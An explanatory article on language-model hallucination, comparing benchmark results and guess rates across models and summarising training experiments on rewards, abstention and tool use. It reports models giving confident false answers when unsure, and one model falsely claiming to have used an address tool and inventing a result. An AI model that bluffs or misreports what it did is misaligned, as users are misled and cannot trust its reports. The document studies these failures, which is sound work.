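| Share of claims | GPT-5.2-thinking, off | GPT-5.2-thinking, on | Opus 4.5, off | Opus 4.5, on |
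|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Content-grounding failure | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| Real source, unsupported claim | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |

Search barely changed the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that misused a real source. The model's overall hallucination rate fell by 22.7 points, of which 21.7 came from fewer reference failures. With search, some claims that would have cited an invented paper may instead have cited a real one that didn't support them, which would have offset improvements elsewhere. For Opus, search reduced reference failures and halved the share of claims that misused a real source.

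Fan and colleagues offer a likely reason for the difference. Opus cited more encyclopedia-like pages, while GPT-5.2-thinking more often found research papers, which it may not have been able to open. A model that sees only a paper's title and abstract can cite the paper correctly but often can't confirm details of its method or results. It is also easier to support a general statement with an encyclopedia article than a specific one with a paper.

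Opus's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to use. Those sources are fine for someone who wants a general explanation, but a researcher may need the original paper. The experiment didn't give both models the same documents, so it can't separate how well they chose sources from how well they read them.

Fan and colleagues also suggest that titles are easier to recall than details because titles appear in many places online, while a detail of a study may appear only in its full text. This fits the singleton argument by Kalai and colleagues, which predicts more errors on facts that appear only once in the training data. Looking up the full text should help with those facts, but only if the model can open it and uses it. A model that finds the right paper but reads only the abstract still has to guess the details that the abstract leaves out.

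Programming errors followed a similar pattern. Models invented functions more often than packages, although a working program needs correct function names just as much as correct package names. Package names appear often online, but a function's exact behavior may be described only in its documentation.

### Model size, reasoning and later turns

Without search, larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard than smaller models from the same family. The average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Among Anthropic's models, it was 79.5% for Haiku 4.5, 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. Search lowered Opus's rate by 29.8 points, more than the 19.5-point difference between Haiku and Opus without search.

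OpenAI's tests gave a different impression, since o3 with browsing did worse than GPT-5-thinking without it. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the contrast. Search adds less to a biography of a well-known person because a strong model can already recall most of what it needs, whereas even a strong model is unlikely to recall the details of a paper with ten citations.

Reasoning helped some models but not others. Turning it on lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary modes did about equally badly, at 76.8% and 75.8%. More reasoning didn't reliably bring further improvement, as these results for legal cases without search show:

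| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, hallucination rate | GPT-5.2, different sources cited | Opus 4.5, hallucination rate | Opus 4.5, different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 647 | not tested | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 798 | 46.2% | 734 |
| Medium | 33.5% | 882 | 44.7% | 895 |
| High | 25.7% | 920 | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that models write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which creates more opportunities for error. The error rate is a share of the claims checked, so longer answers don't automatically raise it, but they could if the additional claims are more specific and so harder to get right. Even if the rate stays the same, a reader may see more false claims in a longer answer. Opus, for example, cited 46% more sources at high effort than at low effort, while its error rate hardly changed.

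The effect of reasoning on how often models declined to answer also varied. On the short questions about obscure and invented things, GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it, especially when the subject was real but obscure. DeepSeek's models declined less often with reasoning. Whether reasoning makes a model more likely to decline questions it can't answer seems to depend on how its developer trained it.

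Hallucination rates rose over the three turns of a conversation in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes, since each reply is based on the whole conversation. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated the largest share, 34 of 166.

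Repetition is probably only part of the explanation, because most incorrect references didn't reappear. The follow-up questions may also have asked for finer details, which are harder to get right. Separating these causes would require asking the same follow-up question after a correct answer and after an incorrect one. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues observed that those conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent code.

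### Incomplete and unreliable sources

A search that finds only part of the answer can be worse than no search. Joren and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated retrieved passages that contain enough information to answer a question from passages that don't. When the passages were insufficient, models gave wrong answers to questions they had declined to answer without passages. The added text apparently made the questions seem answerable even though it lacked the necessary information.

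An invented example shows why this can be hard to see in an accuracy score. Without retrieval, a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 60. With retrieval, it receives complete passages for 70 questions and answers 66 of them correctly. For the other 30, the passages are relevant but incomplete. If the model declines all 30, it finishes with 66 right and 4 wrong. If it attempts 25 of them and gets only 5 right, it finishes with 71 right and 24 wrong.

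| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 30 | 10 | 60 | 10% | 25% |
| Retrieval, attempts most of the 30 | 71 | 24 | 5 | 24% | 25% |
| Retrieval, declines the 30 | 66 | 4 | 30 | 4% | 6% |

If the model attempts most of the 30 questions, retrieval more than doubles both its right and wrong answers. Selective risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, stays at about 25%. If the model declines all 30, retrieval reduces wrong answers by more than half. The model that guesses still scores higher on accuracy, 71 to 66.

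HalluHard divides the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims the program could check, so its rate is closer to selective risk than to the share wrong. The rate could stay level or fall even if search led a model to make more false claims, because the model might also make many more claims in total.

Search can also find a complete answer that is out of date. If the current guideline recommends five days of antibiotics but the chatbot cites an old one that recommends ten, HalluHard could count the claim as correct, because the source exists and supports it. Fan and colleagues deliberately treat retrieval errors as separate from hallucination.

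A test with known correct answers, such as SimpleQA, would count that claim as an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* describes using a grading model with web access to look for factual errors in the response. This method could also detect the error, but the grader might find the same outdated page and accept the answer.

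## Comparisons between weaker and stronger models

Newer, more capable models usually give fewer false answers to the same questions than older ones. One exception is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which got about twice as many questions about people wrong as the older o1, although it also got more right. Other reported increases in hallucination are only in the guess rate, the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than refusals. Some models with a higher guess rate gave fewer wrong answers overall.

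Nearly all of this evidence comes from closed-book tests, in which a model answers short questions from memory.

### Early signs that larger models did worse

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. They attributed this to larger models being better at reproducing the misconceptions in their training text. The scoring also favored models that gave uninformative answers, because it counted a reply like "I have no comment" as truthful.

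Later models did not follow this pattern. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model did much better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, so most of the improvement came from post-training.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The newer models got more answers right, but they also avoided far fewer questions and often gave plausible but wrong answers instead. People who checked the answers often missed these errors.

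The drop in refusals did not continue. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions on a test where an earlier small OpenAI model had answered almost all of them.

### Why o3 made more errors than o1

OpenAI's (2025) system card for its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, compares them with the older o1. One of the tests, PersonQA, asks questions about people that can be answered with publicly available facts. Accuracy was 0.47 for o1, 0.59 for o3 and 0.36 for o4-mini. The hallucination rate was 0.16 for o1, 0.33 for o3 and 0.48 for o4-mini.

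Recomputing these results under other formulas, as the table does, requires assuming that both figures are shares of all questions and that no reply counted as both correct and hallucinated. Under these assumptions, the models declined the remaining questions.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong (share wrong) | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Declined | 37% | 8% | 16% |
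| Selective risk | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Guess rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |

On this reading, o3 did worse than o1 on all three measures of error. But the system card is ambiguous, because OpenAI also describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". The accuracy and hallucination figures can't both be shares of attempted answers, since they would then add up to 100%, and o1's add up to 63%. If only the accuracy figure left out refusals, selective risk would have fallen from 53% for o1 to 41% for o3, though the share of all questions answered wrongly would still have doubled.

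OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct claims and more false ones. The numbers in the table fit this description. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If both models did equally well on the 63 questions that o1 attempted, o3 got about 41% of the additional 29 right. A low success rate on those questions would not be surprising, because o1 had probably declined the ones it found hardest.

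o1 was wrong in about a quarter of its attempts, and at that rate o3 would have given about 23 wrong answers instead of 33. So about 7 of the 17 additional errors can be attributed to answering more often, and the other 10 to being wrong more often when it answered. Those 10 may all have been on harder questions that o1 declined, or o3 may also have done worse on questions that o1 could answer. OpenAI published only totals, which are consistent with either explanation.

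Whether o3's additional answers were worth giving depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On accuracy alone, o3 scored 12 points higher than o1. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o3's net score was 26 and o1's was 31. Kalai and colleagues would expect a model to answer more often if its developer rewards accuracy alone, but these results don't show that OpenAI's scoring caused o3 to do so. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

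The "more claims" explanation doesn't account for o4-mini's results. Compared with o1, it attempted 21 more questions per 100 but got 11 fewer right and 32 more wrong. OpenAI attributes this to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge. Results on the AA-Omniscience knowledge benchmark support that explanation. Jackson and colleagues list accuracy of 25% for o4-mini, 35% for o1 and 38% for o3. The 48% hallucination rate therefore isn't evidence that models make more errors as they gain knowledge, because o4-mini is newer than o1 but has less knowledge.

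The guess rate makes o3 look worse than o4-mini, at 80% compared with 75%, although o4-mini gave 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

### Two small models with similar knowledge

OpenAI also tested the three models on SimpleQA. o3 answered 49% of questions correctly and 51% wrongly, so it declined almost none. o1 answered 47% correctly and 44% wrongly. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted nine more than o1 and gave two more right answers and seven more wrong ones. The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose only from 48% to 51%, and OpenAI called the effect minor.

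SimpleQA also shows how much a developer can change a model's willingness to guess. The post about the work of Kalai and colleagues compares o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini, a later small model:

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong (share wrong) | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Selective risk | 76% | 54% |
| Guess rate | 99% | 33% |

(The April system card had put o4-mini at 20% right and 79% wrong, so results on this test can vary by a few points.)

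o4-mini answered 51 more questions per 100 than GPT-5-thinking-mini. It gained 2 right answers from them and gave 49 more wrong ones. A ranking by accuracy would still put it first. The newer model had fewer errors by every formula, though it knew no more than the older one. Even so, it was wrong slightly more often than it was right, so it still attempted some questions that it should have declined.

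### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience allows comparisons between many more models, because Artificial Analysis gives the same questions to each new model. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Software generated the questions from authoritative sources, then removed or rewrote any that were ambiguous, too easy, or impossible to answer without seeing the source.

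Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a date. Jackson and colleagues give the models no tools or documents. They tell each model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. They then use a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. They chose this grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did.

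Models have explicit instructions to decline when unsure on AA-Omniscience, so a high guess rate is harder to excuse there than on an ordinary test. On PersonQA, for example, a model that guesses may be responding to an unstated expectation that it should answer.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but their guess rates were 81% and 64%, respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and had the highest net score, 4.8, because it guessed less. Its guess rate was 48%, according to the launch announcement from Jackson and colleagues.

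General ability predicted these results poorly. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability but guessed often. The older Llama 3.1 405B did worse on many other tests but had a higher net score than several more capable models. "More capable" can mean better at reasoning, better informed or better at judging when to answer, and a model can improve at one without improving at the others.

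### More knowledge, a higher guess rate and fewer errors

OpenAI's models show most clearly that the guess rate can rise while the number of errors falls. At launch, GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of the 61% that it didn't get right). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (April 2026) gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a guess rate of 86%, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Its guess rate was five points higher than GPT-5's, but it gave about 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

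GPT-5.5 was slightly better at admitting uncertainty than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, although The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that it looked "more like a step backward than a step forward." Artificial Analysis reported a modest improvement in the guess rate and a net score 14 points higher, mostly because GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly. Its guess rate was still high compared with those of rival models. Claude Opus 4.7's was 36%, and Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20's at 17%.

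The next release fits the description better. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but had a higher guess rate, and that its net score improved a little. The net score is accuracy minus the share of questions answered wrong, so that share can't have changed much if accuracy and the net score both rose only slightly. The extra guessing roughly cancelled out the benefit of failing on fewer questions.

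The same relationship can be used to calculate missing measures for other models. The table uses results that Jackson and colleagues and Artificial Analysis published for the original version of the benchmark. Where they gave accuracy and the net score but no guess rate, the guess rate is calculated from those two figures, and rounding may put it off by a few points. Selective risk excludes partly correct answers.

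| Model | Listed | Accuracy | Share wrong | Selective risk | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mar 2026 | 56% | 40% | 42% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 55% | 22% | 29% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mar 2026 | 46% | 32% | 41% | 60% |
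| Claude Opus 5 | Aug 2026 | 61% | 24% | 28% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Aug 2026 | 65% | 22% | 25% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |

The closest to a controlled comparison in the table is between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They answered almost exactly the same share of questions correctly, but the later model gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 40. As with OpenAI's two small models on SimpleQA, the difference was in how often the model declined to answer when it didn't have the correct answer.

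Hallucination didn't rise or fall steadily across Anthropic's models. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Opus 4.6, accuracy rose by ten points and the guess rate by twelve, while the share of questions answered wrongly hardly changed. Opus 4.7 had a much lower guess rate, 36%. Its accuracy was at most 56%, the third-highest figure on the April 2026 list, and probably at least 46%, the figure for Opus 4.6. If so, it gave between 16 and 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 24 for Opus 5.

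If so, Opus 5 had more knowledge than Opus 4.7 but gave more false answers. Its selective risk of 28% is within the 22% to 30% implied for Opus 4.7, so its answers may have been no less reliable. Opus 5 gave more wrong answers at least partly because it answered more questions. Fable 5.1 also seems to have given slightly more wrong answers than Fable 5, but the difference is about two points, close to what rounding could produce.

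The guess rate of OpenAI's models didn't keep rising, either. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-6 Astra with a net score of 44, the highest at the time. Its accuracy was at most 65%, because Claude models had the three highest accuracies and the lowest of those was 65%. Allowing for rounding, it therefore got at most about 22% of the questions wrong, and its guess rate was at most about 64%. It gave far fewer false answers than GPT-5.5 and abstained on a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

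### The lowest guess rate can belong to the least informed model

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guess rate in the September list, at 1%. It is a very small model, and in the Jackson and colleagues list from March 2026, models with about a billion parameters answered no more than 7% of the questions correctly. A model can have a very low guess rate by declining to answer nearly every question, which is safe but of little use to someone who wants an answer.

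In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models score lower on it, so a drop between the two versions doesn't mean that a model got worse.

An advantage of the guess rate is that adding or removing questions that every model can answer doesn't change it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. If the testers remove 20 questions that it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its share wrong rises from 20% to 25%, though none of its answers have changed. Its guess rate stays at 50%. The share wrong is meaningful only for a particular set of questions.

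On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The model therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong and has a guess rate of about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). Fable 5.1's 67% accuracy was on the original questions, so the 12-point difference isn't the size of the improvement. Most models score lower on version 1.1, so the real improvement is probably larger.

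Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest guess rate on version 1.1, at 4%, so it must have answered no more than about 4% of the questions incorrectly. But it answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Its net score isn't among the top three, the lowest of which is 64, so it can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

Which of these two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With the benchmark's penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of 3, its score would drop to 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which answers about half of the questions correctly, would score higher. A lawyer checking a filing deadline might prefer the model that declines to answer, while someone looking for leads to check later might prefer the one that knows more.

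### Objections to the benchmark

AA-Omniscience doesn't allow searching, but many people use chatbots that can search the web. A model that guesses a date without tools might look it up if it could. The guess rate doesn't measure how often the model would do so, or whether it would then report the source correctly.

Jackson and colleagues argue that memory matters even for models with search, because a model needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. Their example is a question about "MCP", which in AI usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model with too little knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. They also suggest that models with little knowledge but a low guess rate may be suited to tool use, since a model that recognizes gaps in its knowledge can look up what is missing. Both arguments are plausible, but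 the benchmark doesn't test either.

The grading also doesn't account for hedging. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model says it isn't sure, because "not attempted" applies only when the model gives no answer. If a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, then "It may be 1987, but I'm not certain" is at most a mild case, and the guess rate exaggerates the problem for a model that often expresses doubt. Sadi and colleagues found that about three-quarters of wrong answers in their experiment had no hedge, so excluding hedged answers probably wouldn't remove most of the errors. However, they tested different models and didn't tell them to decline when unsure.

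The choice of questions could also make older models look worse. Artificial Analysis tried the questions on models from several leading developers and used the results to make sure the set was hard enough. If that meant dropping questions the 2025 models could answer, the remaining ones would be especially hard for those models, and later models would seem to have improved more than they had. The size of this effect is unknown, and it can't explain differences between two later models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

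Two other concerns seem less serious. Newer models might do better because their training data are more recent, but fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information first published in 2025. Developers might also have trained their models on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis made public. Memorizing those answers should have raised models' scores on the public questions, but Artificial Analysis found that when version 1.1 launched, the net scores of 86 models were slightly lower on the public questions than on the private ones, by an average of 0.2 points.

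### Invented references have become rare

AA-Omniscience measures how models do on questions chosen to be difficult. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, instead checked whether well-known weaknesses of older models still exist. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

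The study measured the size of each finding's effect in each model, relative to the effect in the original paper, and fitted a trend over time. A finding counted as expired if its trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026. Of the findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

On average, recent models invent references less often than GPT-3.5 did. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. When Queen and Zou repeated this test with newer models, several of them, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rarely invented a reference, but some others still did.

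Other kinds of hallucination have declined less. False statements about specialized subjects and invented software packages are both in the "weakened" group. This fits the theory that rare facts are the hardest to learn, and the results from AA-Omniscience, where the best models still get more than a tenth of difficult questions wrong.

The result for references is encouraging but narrow, because a real reference may still not support the claim it is cited for. Results also depend on the topic. Fan and colleagues found reference failures in more than a quarter of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims when it answered specialized research questions without search. That model was less than a year old when Queen and Zou published their results, so either models improved quickly during 2026, or short literature reviews are an easier test, or both.

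Developers have also had years to fix failures that attracted this much attention. Queen and Zou's expired findings include miscounting letters in words, a mistake for which chatbots were widely mocked. Scores on a famous test can improve because models have become better in general or because developers trained them on that particular problem, and the improvement would look the same either way.

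### Which increases depend on the formula

OpenAI's o3 is the best-supported case of a newer and better-informed model hallucinating more than its predecessor, o1. On PersonQA, the share wrong doubled and the guess rate rose. Selective risk also rose, unless OpenAI calculated accuracy from attempted answers only. All three also rose on SimpleQA, but by less. Most likely, o3 knew somewhat more than o1 and was much more willing to answer when it didn't know.

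Whether hallucination increased from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 depends partly on the formula used to measure it. Assuming that Opus 4.7 was at least as accurate as Opus 4.6, the share of questions answered wrongly and the guess rate both rose, but the chance that a given answer was false may not have changed. A user who asks both models the same 100 questions would get more false statements from Opus 5, along with more true ones.

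Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the increase appears only in the guess rate. The share of questions answered wrongly fell by a quarter, and selective risk fell from 56% to 39%. GPT-5.5 was slightly more likely to bluff when it didn't know the answer, but it gave fewer false answers overall.

None of these comparisons supports a general rule that more capable models hallucinate more. On HalluHard, larger models hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same family, and the most accurate models on AA-Omniscience in late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers than the most accurate models of a year earlier. But the exceptions show that a developer can release a better-informed model that gives more false answers.

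### Why released models can't reveal the cause

Two models usually differ in many ways at once, which may include their size, training text, amount of reinforcement learning, rewards and instructions about when to decline. Developers publish few of these details. o3 came after o1 and had more training of several kinds, so its errors on PersonQA can't be traced to any one cause, such as reasoning training or different rewards for answering.

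The same model can score quite differently depending on its reasoning setting. In the March list from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 28% of the questions correctly with minimal reasoning and 41% with high reasoning. GPT-5.2 went from 29% without reasoning to 44% at its highest setting, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 28% with and without reasoning. If one model is tested at a low setting and another at a high one, the difference in their scores may be due more to the settings than to the models.

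Some listings combine two models. In the list from Jackson and colleagues, the August entry for Claude Fable 5 includes Opus 4.8 as a fallback, which takes over in some cases. A few of the answers credited to Fable 5, right or wrong, may therefore have come from Opus 4.8.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-thinking-mini each gave far fewer wrong answers than an earlier model with nearly equal accuracy, so a lack of knowledge can't explain how often the earlier models were wrong. It is still unclear why the later models declined to answer more often, because their developers changed more than one thing between releases. Finding the cause takes an experiment that starts from one model, changes one part of its training and gives every resulting version the same questions.

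## Training experiments on what makes hallucination rise

Training can make a model hallucinate more, mainly by making it less likely to decline to answer. In the clearest experiment, researchers trained the same model twice and changed only the reward for "I don't know". The model answered 63% of questions wrongly when "I don't know" was penalized as much as a wrong answer, and 21% when it wasn't penalized. Other experiments suggest that training a model to reason step by step can make it more likely to make up tools it doesn't have, and that rewarding a right answer also reinforces false statements in the reasoning before it. Most of these experiments used small open models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in leading models.

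### How training can reward a lucky guess

In reinforcement learning on final answers, the model writes several answers to each question and a program checks only whether each final answer is right. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A common method called GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

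Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a model answers a question eight times and gets it right once, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven has an advantage of −0.38. If it gets the question right seven times, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.38. A rare right answer therefore changes the model much more than a common one, whether the model worked it out or guessed.

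If one of the seven failed attempts was "I don't know", it gets the same −0.38 as an invented answer. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore never pushes the model toward declining to answer.

Reinforcing a lucky guess does little harm on the training question, because the model learns a correct answer to it. But the model may also learn to guess on new questions, where most of its guesses would be wrong.

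### Changing only the reward for "I don't know"

If Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring is right, models will guess less when declining to answer scores better than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One version earned +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other was scored the same way, except that it earned 0 for admitting uncertainty. The table shows Llama's average results on four sets of factual questions.

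| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, before training | 32% | 53% | 15% | 62% |
| No retrieval, two-way reward | 37% | 63% | 0% | 63% |
| No retrieval, three-way reward | 31% | 21% | 49% | 40% |
| Retrieval, before training | 38% | 54% | 8% | 59% |
| Retrieval, two-way reward | 52% | 48% | 0% | 48% |
| Retrieval, three-way reward | 44% | 19% | 37% | 30% |

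Without retrieval, the two-way reward raised the share of questions the model got wrong by ten percentage points but barely changed selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong. Errors rose mainly because the model had stopped declining to answer. OpenAI's o3 also answered many more questions than o1 and gave more wrong answers, but its selective risk probably rose too.

Although the three-way reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points compared with the two-way reward, it also lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points, depending on the model and whether it had retrieval. Accuracy fell most on questions that require combining several facts. Without retrieval, Qwen declined to answer about 91% of these and got only 4% right, compared with 13% under the two-way reward.

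For Llama, changing the reward prevented more errors than adding retrieval did. With the two-way reward, retrieval lowered the share of questions Llama answered wrongly from 63% to 48%. With the three-way reward, that share was 21% without retrieval, and retrieval lowered it by only two points. But retrieval also raised accuracy with the three-way reward from 31% to 44%, so it turned many refusals into right answers.

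Like reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning can remove refusals. It trains a model to imitate example answers. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples that all gave an answer, the model without retrieval got 75% of the questions wrong and 25% right, both worse than before training.

### Problems with no answer

A model trained only on solvable problems may treat every problem as solvable. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems, then gave them problems with no answer. In one, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers, and the model must identify it from the average of the rest. The researchers had removed the detail that the integers start at 1. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

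Each prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct did this on 30% of one set of unanswerable math problems before training and 8% after. The other models also refused less often after training, though none had been good at it before.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing to answer those. The table compares models trained without and with this change.

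| Model | Refused unanswerable math | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Right on school math | Right on competition math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

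Three of the four models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems. The smallest needed a larger share of such problems in its training. Accuracy losses were small on school math but reached ten points on the competition problems, of which there were only 40. In a sample the researchers checked, about 13% of the altered problems weren't properly unanswerable, so the training sometimes rewarded refusals it shouldn't have.

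The 99% refusal rate on factual questions does not show that the model can tell which factual questions are answerable. The rate covers only questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, and all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse most factual questions would get the same score. The reward also required the exact words "I don't know". A model that asked a clarifying question, such as which number the set started with, would have received no reward, even though that would be the most useful reply.

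*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a clarifying question as a good response. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that models shouldn't answer outright. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without saying what the dog weighs.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in math and science. The models' reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were definite anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* similarly concludes that reasoning models internally detect that some problems have no solution but don't include this in their answers. If that is right, part of the problem is what these models learn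 to put in a final answer, even when they have detected that a problem has no solution.

One of the two reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer with Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred replies, although on questions that left out necessary context, it fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Abstention then fell during reinforcement learning on math and instructions that a program could check.

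Letting a reasoning model reason for longer didn't fix this. As the limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), accuracy improved, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 had mixed results at different effort settings. Instructions describing when not to answer helped both reasoning and ordinary models, without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions.

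### Inventing tools

Tool hallucination matters here because search is a tool, and a model has to recognize when it doesn't have the tool it needs. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests, such as finding a restaurant's address, that each needed one of 296 tools. In half the tests the model had no tools, and in the other half it had only an unrelated one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. In one reply, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct said that it had used an address tool and gave the result as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

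The researchers first trained this model with reinforcement learning to reason and use tools. Its rate of tool hallucination rose as its score on the training task improved. The model may just have learned to call tools too readily, so they trained another copy only on school math problems, without tools, and its rate of tool hallucination also rose.

They then compared two training runs with the same data, rewards and settings. In one, the model had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, while in the other it called the tool directly.

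| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an unrelated tool | Score on training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning in general, causes most of the increase. The comparison supports this, but the model that reasoned also learned the task much better. Its score rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other model. The task rewarded successful tool use, so the model that reasoned may have hallucinated more because it had formed a stronger habit of using tools. Comparing the two models at equal scores would help separate these explanations.

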